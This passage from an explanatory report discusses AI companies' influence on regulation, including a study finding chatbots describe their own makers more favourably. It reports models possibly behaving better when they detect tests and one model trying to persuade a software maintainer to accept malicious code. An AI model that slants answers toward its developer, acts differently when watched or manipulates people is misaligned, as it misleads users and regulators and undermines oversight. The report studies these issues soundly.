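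The last case comes closest to showing an effect on policy, but the board might have rejected the rules anyway, because gas companies and local governments had also campaigned against them. Some of the comments may also have come from people who fully agreed with them. Mass comments probably also have more influence on a board like this one than on a US federal agency. A federal agency has to answer the arguments in its comments and is not supposed to count them like votes, so a thousand versions of one argument should carry no more weight than one. Most members of the Southern California board are local politicians, who have more reason to care how many comments they receive.

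Before language models, an agency could spot a form letter because thousands of people had sent identical text. A model can give each letter its own wording and personal story, which makes it harder to tell an organised campaign from public feeling and adds to agencies' information overload.

People have used the same methods in the debate over AI policy. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It found hundreds of fake social media accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts that the accounts persuaded anyone. Their support for Nvidia doesn't prove that Nvidia ran them, since investors or a contractor acting alone might have the same aim.

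### Do chatbots protect their makers?

A company may not need to campaign if its chatbot describes it more favourably than other sources do. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested 21 models from seven companies for this bias. They collected 206 negative news stories about those companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology site Hacker News, and asked the models to discuss them using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked for a summary, whether the story was accurate, or whether the user should cancel a subscription. One asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more, and another asked how regulators should respond.

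Other AI models then graded each answer for its tone, its content and whether it left anything out. Finke and Casper used the grades to check whether a model's answers were gentler on its own maker, after allowing for how gentle its answers were in general and how bad each scandal was.

In an invented example, answers score from 0 (entirely unfavourable to the company in the story) to 1 (entirely favourable). Company X's models average 0.50 on stories about X and 0.40 on stories about its rivals, a gap of 0.10. Everyone else's models average 0.42 and 0.40 on the same two sets of stories, so the stories about X seem slightly milder, by 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 from 0.10 leaves 0.08, the partiality of X's models towards X.

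| Company | Partiality towards itself | Clear evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

On the graders' five-point scale, xAI's result amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A reader would probably never notice OpenAI's tilt in a single conversation. xAI's would be easier to notice, but only by asking several models the same question. In one of the study's examples, the prompt included an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked a DeepSeek model whether DeepSeek should face more regulation. The model answered no and added that OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose their examples because they were unusually favourable, so most answers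 were less protective than this one.

The researchers checked several other explanations. A model might doubt a story because the story broke after its training ended, but allowing for this barely changed the results. The grading models showed no sign of favouring their own makers. The choice of stories is a larger uncertainty for DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they had received less coverage and the researchers had to add some stories by hand.

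Scepticism about the stories may explain part of Anthropic's result. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. In some of these answers, the model suggested that the user might be testing whether it would accept a fabricated document about its maker. This could be self-protection, or the models could have enough information about Anthropic for some stories to seem unlikely. Two of Anthropic's models also sometimes disclosed a conflict of interest, which no other company's models did.

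Models may also behave better than usual when they detect signs of a test. At all four companies whose models clearly favoured their maker, the newest model was the least biased. That might mean the bias is declining, or that newer models are better at detecting tests.

Finke and Casper offer three possible causes, and more than one may apply. A company may have trained or instructed its models to protect it. Something close to this happened at xAI, whose head of engineering confirmed in February 2025 that somebody had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to make it disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The tilt may also be an accident of training, for instance if the training data includes a lot of text by people who like the company. Or a model may have independently developed the goal of protecting its maker.

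The experiment can't distinguish between these, and the last has the least direct support. But models do sometimes try to influence people without instructions. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a model working on a cybersecurity challenge that summer, which tried to talk the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The model did this to complete its task, and nothing suggests that it was trying to help its developer.

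Whether a tilt could lead to regulatory capture depends partly on its cause. An accidental tilt would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, even if it weakened a rule. A company that learned about the tilt from *Corporate Loyalty* and chose not to correct it would be harder to excuse.

Nobody has shown that this partiality has affected regulation. The study measured what models wrote, not what readers then believed, and the covert arguments in Velez and colleagues' experiment changed people's views very little in eight weeks. A slightly generous answer about OpenAI is unlikely to change any law by influencing a single user, though the effect could be larger if that user is writing the law.

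### When officials use the companies' models

Officials already use commercial models for work of this kind. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1. The next month, leaders of the House of Representatives announced that up to 6,000 staff would get Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In Britain, New Scientist obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AI, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The question was innocent, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was one of the companies that wanted those businesses to adopt AI.

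Some governments use AI models to sort the public's views. The British government built a tool called Consult to group responses to official consultations by theme. Consult is part of a set of tools that relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government first used Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the results were very close to those of human officials. A consultation on AI rules would be a harder test, because the models would be sorting responses from the companies that made them.

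Models have also drafted laws and regulations. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. In a demonstration, staff heard that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel told them that rules didn't have to be very good, just good enough.

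The same department sets safety standards for self-driving cars, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which operates them. If officials used Gemini to draft a rule on self-driving cars, Google's model would be helping to regulate Google's sister company. That isn't evidence of bias, and *Corporate Loyalty* found no bias towards Google in Google's models. But it tested them on news stories, and a model that is fair about a scandal could still word a technical definition in a way that suits Waymo.

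Even a small tilt could matter in drafting, because a regulation contains many choices that seem too minor to argue about. For example, an official might ask a model to define a reportable incident, and either a broad or a narrow definition would be reasonable. To use invented figures, if a neutral model chose the version that suits its maker 50% of the time and a tilted one did so 54% of the time, about 20 more of every 500 such choices would favour the company. Each would look sensible by itself, and an auditor would need to examine around 1,200 choices to have a good chance of telling the two models apart.

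Officials who read the drafts carefully, lawyers, ministers and people commenting on the proposal would reverse some of those choices. Their scrutiny protects best on contested points, so bias would survive most easily in passages that nobody outside the company thinks important.

Using several companies' models would help expose some biases. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give different answers about a clause, an official has a reason to look more closely. But the developers share some interests, such as avoiding heavy liability for what their models do, and their models might share a bias towards those interests. Finke and Casper's method would miss this bias, because it measures how much more favourably each model treats its own maker than the other companies. If all seven companies' models were equally biased against recommending AI regulation, they could all score zero.

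Dependence on models could also reduce the value of the free staff work that Hall and Deardorff described lobbyists doing for legislators. A congressional aide who once needed a lobbyist to draft an amendment can now get a draft from a chatbot in a minute. Most industries lose influence when this happens, but an AI developer may not, because the aide who stops calling its lobbyist may be using its model instead.

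## Which safeguards against capture work?

Governments can discourage capture by raising the price of influence (C) or lowering the stake (V). They can raise C by paying someone to argue against the industry, hiring their own experts, or making access harder to buy. They can lower V by limiting the valuable favours officials can grant. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from older industries, and the best evidence concerns electricity bills.

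### Paying for an opponent

An organised rival makes influence more expensive in Grossman and Helpman's model, but the public rarely organises itself. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. They argued that officials and companies that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, but that familiarity also makes capture and corruption easier. Governments can respond by rotating staff, making each agency responsible for several industries or limiting officials' discretion, but these measures also make cooperation harder.

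*Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes guarding against capture by adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to sue a company when the regulator would not. The company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew too friendly with the industry might lose its place.

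A group can influence a committee without attending every meeting. In the early 1980s one of the two men worked for an Australian federation of consumer organisations that had enough people to sit on only about 50 product standards committees. It sometimes turned down a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body knew that the federation could still join and cause political trouble, so it had a reason to warn the federation about important decisions. Charities that can't afford to send staff to Europe's AI standards committees could try the same tactic.

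Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence. Rights to take part may also help the industry most, because it can afford to use them. Woods, in *Regulatory democracy reconsidered*, lists this as one of four conflicting predictions in the literature. The others are that these rights lead to stricter rules, that they have no effect, and that their effect depends on which side is stronger.

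Somebody also has to choose the group. *Tripartism* discusses letting political parties put their choices to voters, or giving every citizen a voucher to spend on a group. The choice would be difficult in AI, where a group worried about human extinction and one worried about discrimination might want an agency to prioritize different problems.

US electricity regulation provides a real-world test of one safeguard, publicly funded consumer advocates. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up advocates to appear before the commissions that set electricity rates. They have no vote, but they can see the utilities' filings, call expert witnesses and appeal to the courts. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined 1,349 rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. In states with advocates, commissions allowed utilities a return on equity that was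 0.45 percentage points lower on average. For the average utility, this reduced operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. A typical advocate's office had a budget of $1 million to $2 million, so its effect on a single utility could be worth four to eight times its budget.

In 2006, for example, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison sought a $337 million rate increase and an 11% return on equity. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The state commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commissioners settled on 10.045%. Commissioners can't simply ignore such evidence, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the record.

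States that created advocates may have been friendlier to consumers anyway. Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out with changes over time and a statistical method that allows for unmeasured differences between states. Advocates also shifted costs from households to businesses, since household rates fell relative to business rates. RMI, an energy research group, cites an estimate that advocates saved households $42 a year, or 3.6% of their bills, but businesses may have paid for part of that saving.

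A public advocate on AI would have a harder job than one on utility rates. A US utility needs a commission's approval to raise its rates, but a frontier developer generally needs nobody's approval to release a model, so there is no hearing for an advocate to attend. The benefit of a stricter safety test is also harder to measure than the savings from a lower bill. Still, states could give an advocate the right to see and challenge what developers file, for about the cost of a few lobbyists.

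### Government engineers and public research

An agency with its own engineers can check what a company tells it. Wei and colleagues think government and the groups that scrutinise it urgently need this kind of expertise. They recommend full funding for the US standards agency and independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much it can cost a government to employ its own AI experts. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It was advertising salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service, but frontier developers often pay several times as much.

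The institute's annual budget is about three times what Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together were spending on US federal lobbying, at an annual rate. It is also roughly what Anthropic took in every 12 hours in the third quarter of 2026, but the lobbying comparison is more useful because a government needs to match the effort companies put into persuading it, not their sales.

Money isn't always the main obstacle to hiring. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, who is sceptical of government regulation, accepts that the British and US institutes recruited capable people willing to put up with government pay and procedures. He is more worried about whether legislators will keep up the funding. The US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems, even though the controls often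 had support from both parties. Industry can also lobby to cut an agency's budget if it can't win technical arguments with the agency's engineers.

In 2024 the US government began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers computing power. But the programme relied partly on contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the researchers still depended on the industry for some of their computing power.

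### Jobs, lobbying and election money

Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Former US senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former members of the House one year. The wait should make their contacts less valuable, because some of those contacts will have left office before it ends. Lobbyists do tend to earn less once a senator they worked for has left office.

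These rules restrict lobbying but still allow a lot of advisory work. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, left Congress in 2005 and advised clients for about a decade before he registered as a lobbyist in 2016. When Rishi Sunak began advising Anthropic and Microsoft, Britain's appointments committee told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, but it had no power to punish former ministers who ignored its advice.

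Longer bans would also deter some experts from joining the government. Training the offices that review conflicts of interest would be an improvement with fewer drawbacks. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that these reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices didn't know what jobs at technology companies involved.

Lobbyists can respond to disclosure rules by not registering. According to OpenSecrets, the number of registered federal lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 in 2007 to about 12,000 in 2013, while reported spending on lobbying rose. Congress had tightened the reporting rules in 2007, and in 2009 President Obama restricted the hiring of registered lobbyists in his administration. Both changes gave people a reason not to register. The recession probably also explains part of the fall.

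Most experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough to curb the industry's influence. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials would help only slightly. Another viewed the existing US lobbying law more favorably and considered it strictly enforced, but Daschle's decade off the register casts doubt on that. Congress could extend the registration requirement to people who give paid strategic advice, but a broad definition of lobbying would also cover ordinary lawyers, and the Constitution protects the right to petition the government.

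Limits on election money face a larger constitutional obstacle. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of donors, stronger rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects independent election spending by corporations, but it upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one. Congress can therefore require more disclosure and stricter separation between outside spenders and candidates. Capping a super PAC's spending, though, would require either a reversal by the court or a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

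Governments can still restrict direct gifts to candidates, but the evidence on whether this prevents capture is mixed. From 2006, electric utility holding companies could give directly to politicians or parties in 30 states, while the other 20 continued to prohibit such gifts. *Power Play* compared the returns that commissions allowed in the two groups and found that utilities benefited from being able to donate. Alexander Fouirnaies and Anthony Fowler (2021) found no such benefit for insurance companies when states relaxed their donation limits.

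Limits on gifts would miss most AI election money because it goes through super PACs. Disclosure may be more useful because it lets voters see who is paying for an advertisement. That matters more after the 2026 campaign, in which candidates could gain votes by attacking technology companies.

### Giving officials less to decide

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole looked for ways to lower V. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they modelled a legislature that relies on an agency to learn a company's costs. The company may reward the agency for keeping quiet.

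Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility can do a job for $80 million, but Congress believes it might cost $100 million. If Congress pays a fixed $100 million, the utility keeps $20 million as long as the agency hides the true cost, so V is $20 million. If Congress instead repays the utility's actual costs plus a quarter of any saving below $100 million, the utility receives $85 million, so V is only $5 million. Congress then needs much less money to outbid the utility for the agency's honesty.

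But the utility now has less reason to become efficient. An improvement that costs its managers $2 million in unpaid effort and saves $6 million is worthwhile under the fixed price. Under the new scheme the utility keeps only $1.5 million of the saving, so it doesn't make the improvement. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture justifies weaker incentives of this kind for regulated companies.

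They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature ignorant. According to a summary of the working paper *The politics of government decision-making*, regulation does not simply go to the group willing to pay most. Neither a large V nor large revenue is therefore enough to win.

AI regulators seldom set prices, so the model applies to them only by analogy. Suppose one official can delay a new AI model by three months if she thinks it unsafe, and the delay would cost its developer $3 billion. The developer then has an enormous stake in her opinion. If the law instead required every AI model to pass the same published test, run by staff the developer did not choose, her opinion would matter much less to the developer. The developer would still try to influence the test's design, but it would have to do so earlier, and its rivals and critics would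 have a chance to object.

Fixed rules go out of date quickly in AI. Ball points out that many legal thresholds predated reasoning models, which improve through extra training after the main training run. These thresholds would have missed some of the most advanced models of the time, and an official with no discretion could not have added those models. Legislators could partly solve this problem by letting officials tighten a test quickly but requiring public notice and reasons before they loosen it. That would protect against capture that weakens the rules, though an incumbent might then press for tests that only it could pass.

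### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would set goals and license private regulators to meet them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

For example, a government might want high confidence that frontier models can't help terrorists make biological weapons. An expert panel would license testing firms that could provide this confidence, and recheck their methods as models improved. Developers would choose between licensed firms on cost and efficiency. In theory they couldn't choose a more lenient one, because any firm that failed to meet the government's goal would lose its licence.

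Hadfield and Clark give several reasons why such a system might make governments' job easier. Officials might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They would have several sources of technical advice, and each private regulator would have a motive to expose rivals that cheated. The potential profits might also attract engineers and investors to AI testing.

Private regulators could win customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and cite the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. They also say that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier. A private regulator with so few possible customers would be under strong pressure to keep each one. Assigning regulators to companies at random, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat,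 would remove that pressure, but also much of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study how governments might pay private regulators to do careful work. In the model, AI companies see how much effort a regulator makes before they decide how safely to behave. In a simplified version with invented figures, careful testing costs a regulator $1 million. Companies behave safely if their regulator is careful and unsafely if it is careless, and a careless regulator catches nothing.

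| How the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million to everyone | $2 million | $3 million |
| $3 million for catching an unsafe company | −$1 million | $0 |
| $3 million unless it finds that the regulator missed something, and it finds every miss | $2 million | $0 |
| The same, but it finds one miss in four | $2 million | $2.25 million on average |

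Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because a good regulator deters the behaviour it would be paid for catching. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. With these figures, that works only if the government discovers more than a third of the misses, so the government still needs good engineers of its own. Their model also has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than the frontier has today.

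Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that met a private regulator's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the government revoked a negligent regulator's licence, every developer it oversaw would lose that protection, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. But this penalty may be too severe to use. A government might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits because of one regulator's failure, and the companies would know that.

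### Would a central AI agency be captured?

Ball prefers private regulators partly because he expects a central AI agency to be captured, either by developers that know more than it does or by industries that AI threatens. For example, doctors or lawyers might persuade it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. Some of these checks would protect patients and clients, but others would mainly protect the professionals' incomes. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, because a single agency would give every threatened industry one place to slow AI down.

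Having many rival lobbies may make a central agency harder to capture. Hospitals, publishers and AI developers would often want different things, and each would have reason to point out the others' weak arguments. *Tripartism* lists making an agency responsible for several industries among the standard remedies for capture, and the railway commission Huntington studied served the railways best once they were its only reliable supporters. The lobbies could still agree on policies that hurt consumers, such as rules protecting both established professions and established AI companies. Moving the decision to legislators wouldn't prevent this, since they face the same lobbies and have already weakened AI bills in California and New York.

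Ball's system would also need a central body, a government commission to license the private regulators. The commission could approve, investigate and remove them but would not have broad powers to write rules, so AI companies and their opponents would have less to gain by capturing it. But if every private regulator overlooked the same danger, the commission could do little except revoke their licences.
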